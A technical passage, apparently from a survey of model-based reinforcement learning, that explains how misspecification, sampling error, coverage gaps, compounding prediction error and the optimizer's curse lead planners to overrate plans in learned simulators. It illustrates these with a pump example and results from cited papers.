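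*True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) studies whether the best-in-class parameter is useful for decisions in a family of linear estimation problems common in economics. It removes sampling error by assuming that the decision-maker knows the distribution of the data exactly. Acting on the best-in-class value is then justified only under beliefs that treat misspecification as negligible, and the decision-maker has to keep assuming it is as small as possible even when the data show that the model fits badly. Small changes to those beliefs remove this justification. The paper proposes an interval centred on the best-in-class value, whose width grows with the remaining misfit and doesn't shrink to zero with more data. The interval is valid on average under a stated class of beliefs about the model's error. Most of the results assume that the data impose more conditions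 than the model has parameters, because otherwise a wrong model can fit perfectly and leave no misfit to measure.

### Distribution shift multiplies the error

The pump model fitted to data with 10% hot days has a mean squared error in predicted risk of 0.0023 on that mix. When half the days are hot, the error rises 4.6-fold to 0.0105, because hot days are five times as common and the model is least accurate on them. A fixed risk of 0.10 would have been off by 0.08 every day, with a squared error of 0.0064 under any mix. Least-squares fitting does not produce this fixed risk because its error is higher on the logged data.

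Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, work out how bad this can get. Suppose some candidate in the class is within ε of the truth everywhere, and let C be the largest factor by which the new conditions raise the frequency of any input. With n records and a class of |F| candidates, the squared error of ordinary least squares under the new conditions is at most of the order of

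C · ε² + C · log(|F|/δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ, where δ is now the allowed chance of failure. The first term comes from misspecification and the second from sampling error.

Least squares cannot avoid the factor C in the worst case, as a small example shows. One candidate is 0.1 too high everywhere, so its squared error is always 0.01. Another is exact on 96% of the data and just under 0.5 too high on the remaining 4%. Its average squared error is slightly below 0.01, so with enough data least squares chooses it. If a new policy spends all its time in the conditions that made up that 4%, C is 25 and the chosen candidate's squared error rises to nearly 0.25, while the first candidate's would still be 0.01.

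Amortila and colleagues found a method that avoids the multiplication. It compares two candidates only on records where their predictions differ by at least a threshold, such as 3ε, and picks the candidate that does best in its worst comparison. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 excludes most of the data, because the candidates differ by only 0.1 there. On the other 4% they differ by 0.4, and the candidate that is 0.1 too high has a much smaller error. The method's squared error is at most 17ε² plus a sampling term of the same form as before. They also used the method in an algorithm that learns values from a fixed log, where it reduced the misspecification part of the lost value from the order of √C · ε/(1 − γ) to ε/(1 − γ), a fifth as much when C is 25.

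This settles a theoretical question but is hard to use. Amortila and colleagues say that the method doesn't appear to be computationally tractable, and their guarantee improves on ordinary least squares only when C is large. The method would not help with the pump, where ε is 0.08 and the risks, 0.036 and 0.10, differ by much less than the threshold of 0.24. It also requires a candidate that is nearly right everywhere. If every candidate is good only on average over the log, no procedure that has to return a member of the class can avoid the multiplied error.

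### A richer class needs more data

A larger model class can reduce misspecification by lowering ε in the bound above, but it also raises log|F|, which increases sampling error.

Suppose the fast days in the pump's log divide evenly between hot and cool. The one-risk model has a squared error of 0.0064 from misspecification and about 0.084/n from sampling. A model with a separate risk for each temperature removes the misspecification, but each estimate uses half the days, so the sampling error doubles to about 0.167/n.

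| Fast days in the log | Average squared error, one risk | Average squared error, two risks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0148 | 0.0167 |
| 40 | 0.0085 | 0.0042 |
| 100 | 0.0072 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 0.0065 | 0.0002 |

With fewer than about 13 fast days of data, the wrong model, which has only one risk, predicts more accurately on average. The amount of data needed grows quickly when most of the extra detail in a model is irrelevant. A model that also splits the days by nine yes-or-no readings unrelated to breakdowns has 1,024 risks to estimate. Even if the days divide evenly among them, this model needs about 13,400 fast days, or 37 years, to do better than the model with one risk.

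A simple model can therefore be the sensible choice early on, even when its builders know it is wrong. The best size for the model class grows with the amount of logged data. If a project keeps its first simulator for years, its main source of error may shift from too little data to too small a model class without any visible change in its methods.

### Telling the errors apart

Analysts usually start with a learning curve, which shows the model's error on held-out records as it is fitted to more and more of the log. The curve falls as sampling error shrinks. If it levels off above the error that randomness alone would cause, the difference is evidence of misspecification. In the pump example, the error for each fast day is the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with 1 for a breakdown and 0 for none. The one-risk model's average error levels off at 0.090, compared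 with about 0.084 for a perfect model.

The noise level is hard to know. Repeating the same action from the same state would measure it, but if nobody records the temperature, the repeated trials mix hot and cool days and also average 0.090, so the effect of temperature looks like randomness. Another check is to train a more flexible model. If its error levels off lower, the smaller model class was wrong, but if the two error curves meet, both classes may lack the same variable. A curve can also flatten because the training algorithm got stuck.

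Patterns in the residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions, can reveal more about the cause. In 100 fast days divided evenly by temperature, the one-risk model predicts 5 breakdowns on hot days and 5 on cool ones, but the true expected numbers are 9 and 1. Lei and colleagues note that a wrong model of the system typically leaves residuals that are correlated over time, while a correct one should not. If hot weather came in spells, breakdowns would cluster even in a log without temperatures. In the pump example, each day's weather is independent of the previous day's, so a test for correlation over time would find nothing.

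Residual checks can also raise false alarms. Testing twenty irrelevant variables at the usual 5% level will, on average, turn up one apparent pattern. Detecting weak curvature takes a lot of data, even for the simple machine. A check that finds no pattern applies only to the conditions tested. The heart-cell model fitted well at both heart rates, but two of its eight parameters had fallen to the lowest values the analysis allowed, which is a warning sign.

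Collecting data under another policy and refitting is a stronger test. If the model class is right, the two fits should differ only by sampling error, but if it is wrong, the best-in-class model usually changes. With 1,000 fast days from each source, the pump's fitted risk is 0.100 ± 0.009 when half the days are hot and 0.036 ± 0.006 when a tenth are, a difference far too large to be chance. For the simple machine, O'Hagan's estimates from the ranges 0.1 to 4 and 2 to 6 are about three combined standard deviations apart with 91 observations each. With 11 each, they are less than one apart, so the test would not detect the problem.

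Drift between the two periods of data collection can produce the same difference. The test is also uninformative if the data from both policies cover the same mix of conditions. A policy chosen with a wrong model may keep producing data that seem to confirm that model. Lei and colleagues advise choosing validation data far from the calibration data and as close as possible to the intended use. For a planner, this means testing the actions it proposes, which may be expensive or dangerous.

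### What ensembles can and cannot show

An ensemble is a set of models fitted to the same task, usually from different random starting points or different samples of the log. Disagreement among the models is a common measure of uncertainty. It reflects sampling error, because short logs allow different fits, and often rises outside the range of the data.

The spread among models trained on different samples does not measure misspecification. If twenty models each fit a single risk to their own 10,000 fast days, half of them hot, nearly all the fitted risks will lie between 0.094 and 0.106. These estimates are close together, but each is off by about 0.08 on every day.

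Abbas and colleagues found the same thing with neural networks. They trained ensembles on 5,000 points from a wavy curve. Networks that were large enough fitted the curve, and their disagreement rose outside the training range, as it should. Smaller networks missed parts of the curve inside the range, and their disagreement did not show where they were wrong. In Acrobot, the researchers used models with only 4 hidden units and gave simulated runs less weight when the ensemble disagreed. This worked at first, but performance consistently collapsed later in training. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the networks had converged to similar, incorrect parameters, so they disagreed less even though the error remained.

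Building the ensemble from different kinds of models only partly helps. In the ion-channel experiment, Lei and colleagues fitted two structurally different models to data from a third. The two models' errors differed over much of the test, so comparing their predictions would have raised some doubts about them. But both models failed to reproduce the same decay in the current after one of the voltage steps, so their agreement there would have been misleading.

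Abbas and colleagues had more success with learned variance. The network predicts both the next state and the size of its own likely error, and training rewards it for predicting large errors where it fits badly. Planning that relied less on the model where this variance was high avoided the collapse, and even with 4 hidden units it learned faster than the method without a model. In a test with an ensemble of 20 small networks, learned variance tracked the true error better as training went on, while ensemble disagreement tracked it worse. Combining the two worked better than using either alone throughout training.

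Learned variance can also fail to reveal misspecification. In a system with real randomness, it combines noise with misfit. The one-risk pump model gives a variance of 0.090, of which 0.0064 comes from leaving out temperature, but that share can't be determined from the total. Talvitie and colleagues also show that the variance can almost vanish while the model stays just as wrong. When they used ten prize lamps instead of two in their corridor task, the best-fitting model, which treats the lamps as independent, gave a 1 in 59,049 chance of winning. Nearly all simulated arrivals end in the same failure, so the predicted outcomes hardly vary.

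A failed test can show that a model's error is at least a certain size, but passing every test puts no upper limit on the error, a point Andrews and colleagues make for their own class of problems. The tests are most useful together because the three kinds of model error respond differently to new data.

| | Sampling error | Misspecification | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too few records | No model in the class matches the system | The log lacks some states or actions |
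| Example at the pump | One breakdown in ten cool fast days gives a risk of 0.10 instead of 0.02 | One risk for hot and cool days | No fast running on hot days |
| More data from the same policy | Error shrinks | Error settles at that of the best-in-class model | Gap remains |
| Data from a different policy | Error shrinks | Fitted model usually moves, and some error remains | Gap closes if the policy tries the missing actions |
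| Error on held-out records from the same log | Falls as the log grows | Levels off above the noise, if the noise level is known | Can look normal |
| Ensemble members | Disagree, less so as data grow | Can agree on a wrong answer | Often disagree, with no guarantee |
| What removes the error | More records | A better model class, with enough data to fit it | Trying the missing actions, or knowledge from outside the log |

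## How one-step errors grow over a long prediction

Sampling error, misspecification and coverage gaps all cause errors in a simulator's prediction of the next state. A planner usually needs predictions many steps long, and gets them by feeding each predicted state back into the model as the input for the next step. Compounding error is the growth of prediction error in this process. Depending on the system and the model, the error can level off, add up steadily or grow exponentially.

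### The simulation lemma

Suppose the policy is fixed, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's rewards are correct. Let ε be the largest L1 error, over all states, in the model's next-state probabilities under that policy. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, bounds the resulting error in value.

The proof can start from the formula that Chen, Chi and colleagues give for the error in a fixed policy's value, V̂ − V = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P̂ − P)V, which holds whatever the cause of the model's error. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Each row of P̂ − P sums to zero, so measuring values from the midpoint of that range doesn't change the product (P̂ − P)V. No value is further than 1/(2(1 − γ)) from the midpoint, so the discounted one-step error, γ(P̂ − P)V, is at most γε/(2(1 − γ)) in any state. The inverse matrix multiplies this by at most the effective horizon, which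 gives

|V̂ − V| ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)²)

The effective horizon appears twice because the model can introduce a new error at every step, and each error can affect every later reward.

### A tight bound from overlap

Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that this argument overcounts, because it allows another ε/2 of the total probability to be misplaced at every step. With ε = 0.02, that is 1% a step, which adds up to an impossible 200% after 200 steps.

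Their proof instead tracks the overlap between the real system's state distribution after t steps and the model's predicted distribution. This overlap is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It equals 1 minus half the L1 distance, so it is 1 when the distributions are identical. From any one state, the real and predicted next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε/2. At least that fraction of the existing overlap therefore remains after each step, so the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ.

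At worst, the probability outside the overlap earns 1 in one system and 0 in the other. The expected rewards at step t then differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε/2)ᵗ, and the discounted sum of these differences is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

Replacing the difference at step t by tε/2 gives the simulation lemma again. The two bounds therefore nearly agree when errors are small and horizons short, and separate as the horizon grows. With ε = 0.02 they give:

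| γ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, which proves that no smaller bound is possible. The real system has two states, each of which leads only to itself. One gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none. The model is identical except that at each step the rewarding state has a probability ε/2 of moving to the other. For example, a simulator might give a pump that never breaks a 1% chance each day of breaking permanently. At γ = 0.99, the pump is worth 100 in reality and 50.3 in the simulator.

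The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the true risk is 1% a day, a 100-day log has a 37% chance of containing no breakdown, in which case the fitted simulator overrates the pump by 49.7.

The loss is this large because the broken pump never recovers. If it worked again after one idle day, the same ε of 0.02 would change the value by only about 1 out of 100. A worst-case bound must allow for permanent failure, so it can greatly overstate the error for systems that recover quickly. Guaranteeing a value error below 5% of the maximum at γ = 0.99 would require an ε of about 0.001, which takes about 350 times as much data as an ε of 0.02.

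Both bounds also use the largest error in any state, which ordinary training does not control. Luo and colleagues give a version that uses the average error over the logged data and adds a penalty for any difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. This is closer to what a project can measure, but the penalty can be large. At γ = 0.9, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.001 between the two policies can add as much as 8.9 to the bound, when the maximum possible value is 10.

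### Growth in continuous systems

The L1 error is of little use when a deterministic model predicts a continuous quantity. If a cart stops at 1.000 metres and the model predicts 1.001, the two distributions do not overlap, so the L1 error is 2, its maximum. The error would be the same for a prediction of 10 metres, so a useful bound has to account for the distance between the predicted and actual values.

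Let e be the most by which the model misses the next state when it starts from the true one. Let L be the most by which the model can stretch the difference between two states in one step, if the same action is taken in both. After one more step, the existing error has grown by a factor of at most L, and the model has added at most e:

error after h + 1 steps ≤ L · (error after h steps) + e

Starting from no error, the total after h steps is at most

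e(1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹) = e(Lʰ − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply he when L is 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, credits a bound of this form to Asadi and colleagues (2018). With an error of 0.01 per step, the bound gives:

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

Suppose each step of a prediction multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error e. If L is below 1, the total error levels off at e/(1 − L), however long the prediction. If L is above 1, the error grows exponentially until it reaches a physical limit, and a better model helps little. At L = 1.1, cutting e to a tenth extends the usable prediction by only about 24 steps.

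A single L describes the worst case, but a real network stretches some differences between states and shrinks others. *WM-Quant* (2026) studies the errors that arise when a world model runs with low-precision numbers to save computation. To a first approximation, the error made at each step is multiplied at every later step by the Jacobian, the matrix of the network's derivatives with respect to the state. An error in one direction can therefore shrink toward zero while an error of the same size in another direction grows.

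The L in this argument is the model's, so predictions can diverge even if the real system is stable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compares networks with and without layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. Error clearly exploded in 16 of 18 setups without layer normalization, but when it was used, the size of the predicted states stayed steady and error did not explode. The formula also holds with the real system's L in place of the model's, but e must then cover the model's errors at the states it has predicted, which may be far from any state in the log.

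If a policy chooses the actions, an error in the predicted state also changes the next action. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the resulting value error for deterministic systems. The bound is finite only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, where γ is the discount factor, L_f is the stretching factor of the dynamics, and L_π is the largest change in action that a unit difference in state can cause. Under this condition, discounting reduces the weight of later errors faster than the errors can grow.

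This condition is sufficient but can be far from necessary. Suppose the next state is 1.1x + u, and the policy sets u to −0.5x. The difference between two states then shrinks to 0.6 of its size at each step. The bound does not account for the action opposing the error, so it gives a growth factor of 1.65 per step.

For some systems, no moderate L exists. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot near the edge of stability, where a small push to the leg determines whether it falls and collects penalties for a long time. Contact between objects causes similar jumps, because a tiny difference in position can determine whether a gripper touches a block.

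### Inputs that the real system never produces

Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, uses a simple video game to show how a minor flaw in a model can ruin long predictions. A ship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. Each shot has a reward of -1, hitting a target adds 10, and hitting it in line with the bullseye adds another 10. The model predicts every pixel from the current image alone, so it can't tell which way a bullseye is moving, but it can predict everything else perfectly.

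The flaw matters even though a player can score well without hitting bullseyes. The model with the lowest possible one-step error soon generates an image with a misplaced bullseye, which the game would never show. The training data contain no such image, so the model's next prediction is little better than a guess and introduces more errors. Within a few steps, whole targets disappear, which leaves a planner using this model with little reason to fire.

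More play would not fill this gap in the data, because the faulty images come from the model's own predictions and the real game never produces them. Another model in the same class makes the same one-step errors on real images but still predicts sensibly from faulty ones. Both models have the same average one-step error on the log, so that measure can't distinguish them.

### Training on the model's own predictions

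Talvitie's remedy is to include the faulty states in the training data:

1. Start the real system and the model in the same state, and apply the same actions to both.
2. At each step, record the model's predicted state, the action and the real system's next state.
3. Train the model to predict that real next state from its own, possibly wrong, predicted state.

In Talvitie's hallucinated training, the model trains on its own predictions as inputs, so it learns to return to the true course after an error. Talvitie proves that, for deterministic systems and actions chosen without looking at the state, the error on these inputs gives a tighter bound on the value error than ordinary one-step error does.

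In the game, the planner scored each action by averaging 50 random simulated runs of 15 steps. With moving bullseyes, the model class was misspecified, and ordinary training gave a model that was useless for planning, while hallucinated training led to a good policy. With fixed bullseyes, the model class contained a perfect model, and ordinary training did better than hallucinated training because its inputs were clean.

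It can also fail in a random system, where the real run and the model's run may differ by chance. Suppose a coin lands heads in reality and tails in the model, and then stays as it fell. A perfect model predicts that tails will stay tails, but this is counted as an error because the outcome recorded in the training data is heads.

The other failure is a feedback loop. If one model predicts every step, correcting it changes the faulty states it will generate next. A target may be missing from the input image of a training pair but present in the output image, so the model learns that targets appear out of nowhere. In the game with fixed bullseyes, performance got worse as the training runs got longer, even though a perfect model was available. Talvitie avoided this by fitting a separate model for each step, which takes a lot of resources. Keeping the training runs short also worked, but without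 a guarantee.

Luo and colleagues describe another way to avoid faulty inputs, which is to predict several steps at once from the current state and a list of planned actions. The model then never takes its own output as input within that span, but the function it has to learn is harder.

### The dispute over compounding error

Jiang (2024) argues in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that theory does not support the bad reputation of learned models. The simulation lemma's bound grows only linearly with the effective horizon when expressed as a share of the largest possible value. Luo and colleagues call the growth quadratic because they measure value in absolute terms, which itself grows with the horizon.

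Errors also grow in model-free methods, which learn values or policies from experience without a transition model. Many of these methods update the value of one state using their estimate for the next, so errors spread from estimate to estimate. According to Jiang, errors grow at least linearly in nearly all methods that learn from single steps, and often quadratically in popular model-free methods when used for planning.

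Jiang attributes the trouble in practice to the loss function, the measure of error that training minimizes. The theory requires a small L1 error, which maximum likelihood can achieve if the model is probabilistic, the model class contains the true system and the data cover the policy. Many neural models instead output a single next state, and training minimizes its squared distance from the recorded one. A small squared distance does not imply a small L1 error. Jiang cites Talvitie's impossible images as evidence, since a model with a small L1 error would rarely generate them.

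That example only partly supports the argument. The models in Talvitie's game were already probabilistic, and they failed because the model class could not represent the bullseyes' motion. Jiang's guarantee assumes a correct model class, so it does not cover this case. Changing the loss may help when the model class is adequate, but it can't add a variable that the model is missing.

Jiang accepts squared distance as a sound loss when nearby states have similar values, as in standard linear control problems. Exponential growth still matters under this condition because it affects how similar the values are. Suppose that a unit difference in state changes the reward by at most 1, and that each step multiplies state differences by L. The values of two states one unit apart can then differ by up to 1 + γL + γ²L² + …, which at γ = 0.99 is about 9 for L = 0.9 and grows without limit for L = 1.1.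 The linear bound multiplies the one-step error by this sum, so Jiang's result is compatible with the table of L values above.

Choosing a better loss is also difficult, because some alternatives can favor a wrong model. MuZero, a game-playing program, trains its model to predict rewards over several steps without checking the predicted states. Jiang gives a counterexample to this approach in which the real system moves at random to one of two states. Moving left earns 1 in one state and nothing in the other, and moving right does the reverse. The true model has an expected loss of 0.5, because its random draws often differ from the real ones. A wrong model that predicts a reward of 0.5 for either move has a loss of only 0.25. Training therefore selects the wrong model, which values the best policy at 0.5 when it really earns 1. As in Talvitie's coin example, this happens because the loss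 compares two separate random runs.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also seeks improvement by changing the training objective, arguing that Lobel and Parr's result rules out a tighter general bound. Assumptions about a particular system, such as quick recovery from failure, can still give a tighter bound for that system.

### Measured growth in neural world models

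In *SkyJEPA*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in models of a four-rotor drone. They used 20,000 simulated ten-second flights and compared two kinds of model. One predicts the drone's physical state and feeds it back as input, while the other predicts in a learned embedding space and then converts the result to physical quantities. At each prediction depth, they divided a model's error when running on its own output by its error when given the true past states. A ratio above 1 means that feeding predictions back added error.

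The direct model's ratio passed 1 at about step 12 and reached about 2.4 at step 60, three seconds ahead. The embedding model's ratio was higher than the direct model's during the first ten steps but was only about 1.4 at step 60.

| | Direct model | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio at step 60 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Error added per step, near step 30 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Error added per step, near step 60 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

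In both models, each step added more error than the one before. If the formula for continuous states applied with a constant L, these rounded figures would imply an L of about 1.02 for both. The embedding model's advantage would then come from making smaller errors at each step rather than from errors multiplying more slowly.

Rao and colleagues also trained the embedding model on its own predictions, in runs of 20 steps, but much of its final accuracy came from building the physical relations between position, velocity and rotation into the conversion of its output. The average position error was 8.80 metres for the direct model and 5.56 metres for the embedding model with an ordinary network doing the conversion. Building in the physical relations reduced the error to 1.43 metres.

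A model that is more accurate than others over a few steps may not remain so over many. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia et al., 2025) tested four kinds of world model over 90 steps on simple physical tasks. The error of one, which learns rates of change, was relatively low at first but then grew exponentially. The errors of the other three depended less on the length of the prediction. In a task with a spinning object, errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and its state became easy to predict.

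*HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar reversal on four simulated control tasks. Of the three models compared, the paper's own had the lowest error on all four tasks at 3 and 5 steps, on two at 10 steps and on none at 20. TD-MPC2, one of the other two models, started with a much higher error that hardly grew.

The prediction length used in training also matters. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares two models of a four-legged robot on a held-out recording. Both predicted the joint angles to within 0.03 radians up to 32 steps, the length used in training. By step 96, the baseline's predicted pose had collapsed, while the version with adaptive training runs was still within about 0.08 radians at step 160. A test limited to 32 steps would have rated the two models about equally.

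## How a planner selects the plans its model overrates

A simulator can mislead a planner even if its prediction for each plan is right on average. The planner carries out only the plan with the highest predicted value, and it is more likely to choose a plan if the simulator overrates it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen plan's predicted value is therefore too high on average.

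### The optimizer's curse

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the chosen plan with the truly best one. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's, because the planner chose it. Its true value is at most the best plan's. The chosen plan's overestimate (its estimate minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as the best plan's. The best plan's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen plan's average overestimate is at least zero.

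The size of the effect depends on how many plans the planner compares. Suppose all the plans are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Plans compared | Average overestimate for the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Suppose the pump operator, who has no thermometer, can run the pump fast at any of ten valve settings and tests each for 40 days. Every setting has a true breakdown risk of 0.10 and so earns 1 a day. The chance of a log that wrongly favoured fast running was 8% with a single setting, but the chance that at least one of the ten has such a log is 57%. The setting with the fewest logged breakdowns has 1.4 on average, so its predicted earnings average 2.3 a day, more than the 2 a day from running slow.

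Overestimating a plan loses value only when the planner picks it over a better one. If the operator had to run fast, picking the setting with the highest estimate from ten equally good ones would lose nothing, though the earnings would fall short of the estimate. In another of Smith and Winkler's examples, three plans have true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, and the estimates again have errors of standard deviation 1. With Δ at 1, the planner picks the best plan 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. Since every wrong choice loses at least 1, the average loss is at least 0.27. With Δ at 3, the planner picks the best plan 98% of the time and the average overestimate is only 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a Δ of 1 because of a fault in its simulation. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the figures, and the new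 ones show that the overestimate shrinks more slowly as Δ grows than first reported.

Their remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and use Bayes' rule to pull it towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose the true values of such plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 then shrinks to 1.5. An estimate of 4 whose error has a standard deviation of 3 shrinks to 0.4, so the planner should choose the first plan. If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them makes the predictions less extreme but leaves the ranking unchanged. Ben-Haim accepts that this removes the curse but asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. This is a serious difficulty for a learned simulator, because a misspecified model can give a narrow interval around a wrong value.

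### Unlucky samples and fixed flaws

Plans tested in the same simulator share some of its errors, so the table's assumption of independence seldom holds exactly. Smith and Winkler show the effect with two equally good plans, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always identical, it is too high only half the time and the average overestimate is zero. With ten plans and normal errors, a correlation of 0.75 between every pair of errors halves the average overestimate, from 1.54 to 0.77 standard deviations.

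Checking a plan in a second simulator, fitted to fresh data from the same source, reveals overestimates due to sampling error but not those due to misspecification. If the operator tests the ten valve settings for another 40 days each, a different setting will probably look best, and the first winner will earn about 1 a day in the new log, which shows that the earlier estimate was too high. But if the operator refits the one-risk pump model to another long log with few hot days, the plan will again be to run fast every day, and its predicted earnings will again be too high.

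When the simulator has a fixed flaw, a larger search is more likely to include a plan that the flaw affects. Suppose the simulator values every plan exactly, except for one in a thousand that it overrates by 10. A search of ten random plans has a 1% chance of including a flawed one. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. With independent normal errors, by contrast, going from 1,000 plans to 10,000 would raise the average overestimate by only 0.6. The cross-entropy method may reach a flaw with far fewer samples if the simulator also overrates the neighbouring plans, because each round draws new samples around the best plans from the previous round.

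### Model exploitation

By the 1990s, control engineers were writing about planners that exploit model errors. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the phrase "model exploitation" became established after Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper on world models and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues. Other researchers have called much the same problem "planner overfitting".

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a formal definition. Let V(π) be the value of policy π in reality and V̂(π) its value in the model. The model is exploitable, for a given set of policies and a given reward, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

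V(π) > V(π′) and V̂(π) < V̂(π′)

The paper's main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. On such a set, the model is exploitable unless the policies rank exactly the same in the model as in reality, or all of them have equal value in either the model or reality.

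The theorem shows that a model whose ranking of policies differs from the real one must reverse at least one pair. This does not follow from the difference alone, because a model could in principle differ only by giving equal values to policies whose real values differ. The theorem also places a reversed pair inside every open subset of policies, however small. The misrankings therefore cannot be confined to very bad policies and must include some nearly optimal ones.

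The proof uses the way value changes with the action probabilities. At any policy, the real value and the predicted value each have a direction in which they rise fastest. If these directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. A small step forwards and a small step backwards along that change give two policies whose order under the predicted value is the reverse of their order under the real value. If the directions agree throughout the open subset, they must agree for all policies, because value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and such functions cannot match in one region and differ in another. The predicted value then rises whenever the real value rises, so the rankings are identical.

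The pump shows how little such a reversal can matter. Suppose the operator, now with a thermometer, runs fast on a share x of cool days and a share y of hot days. Average daily earnings are

2 + 0.3x − 1.3y

A model that is exact except for a cool-day risk of 0.021 instead of 0.02 predicts earnings of 2 + 0.29x − 1.3y. Always running slow earns 2 a day, while running fast on every cool day and on a random 22.7% of hot days earns 2.005. The model predicts 1.995 for the second policy, so it ranks the two in the wrong order, as the theorem requires. But they differ by only 0.005 units a day, and a planner would choose neither, because the best policy in both the model and reality is to run fast on cool days and slow on hot ones.

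The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that the reversal is large or that a planner will act on it. Among policies within 0.01 of the best real value, choosing the wrong one can't lose more than 0.01. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions. A short list of candidate policies contains no open subset, so an imperfect model may rank all of them correctly. The paper gives an example of three policies that every possible transition model ranks in the same order, but no general condition that guarantees a correct ranking on finite lists.

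### A safe planning horizon

Since tiny reversals are unavoidable, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also asks when large ones are impossible. It counts a reversal as larger than ε only if the two policies differ by more than ε both in reality and in the model, in opposite directions. Let δ be half the largest L1 error in the next-state probabilities for any state and action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No reversal larger than ε can occur if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

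H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's tight bound on the error in a policy's value. If one policy's value is higher than the other's by more than ε in the model but lower by more than ε in the real environment, the errors in the two values add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error exceeds ε. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives H.

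With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. The paper's worst case shows why it can't be longer. A system earns 1 per step in its starting state. One action always keeps it there, while the other has a 1% chance per step of sending it to a dead state that earns nothing. The model swaps the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe action is really worth 11 and the risky one 10, but the model reverses these values, so a planner picks the risky action and loses exactly 1. Any longer horizon would increase the loss.

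| Error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.001 | 33 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |

Extending the horizon from 11 steps to 101 therefore requires an error a hundred times smaller. This takes about 10,000 times as much data, because sampling error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. The requirement is lower if the tolerated reversal, ε, grows with the horizon. At 11 steps, an ε of 1 is an eleventh of the largest possible value. Keeping ε at that proportion over 101 steps requires a δ of 0.001, which takes about 100 times as much data as the 11-step case.

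Misspecification puts a lower limit on δ, so past some point more data won't extend the safe horizon. A coverage gap can be worse, because δ is the largest error anywhere. If the fitted probabilities for one untried action are completely wrong, δ is 1, and the safe horizon for an ε of 1 is only 2 steps. The formula is also of little use for neural world models that predict a single next embedding, because even a slight miss counts as the maximum L1 error, so the best evidence for these models comes from running the plans.

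### Running the plan after every round of search

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested whether longer searches in published world models give better plans. In one task, Wall, an agent has to pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. The model, DINO-WM, predicts how the features of the camera image will change. In each of 30 rounds, the cross-entropy method sampled 300 action sequences and kept the best 30. After each round, the researchers ran the current plan from the original starting point in the task's own simulator, which stands in for reality.

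Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 0.39 after 30 rounds and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost, which measures the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal, kept falling over the first 30 rounds, while the true cost rose after round 11.

To see why, the researchers carried out 50 of a round's candidate plans and compared their predicted and true costs. At round 10, the true difference in cost between two candidates was on average 85% of the predicted difference. At round 20, it was only 44%, so the search was by then choosing plans mainly on the basis of the model's errors.

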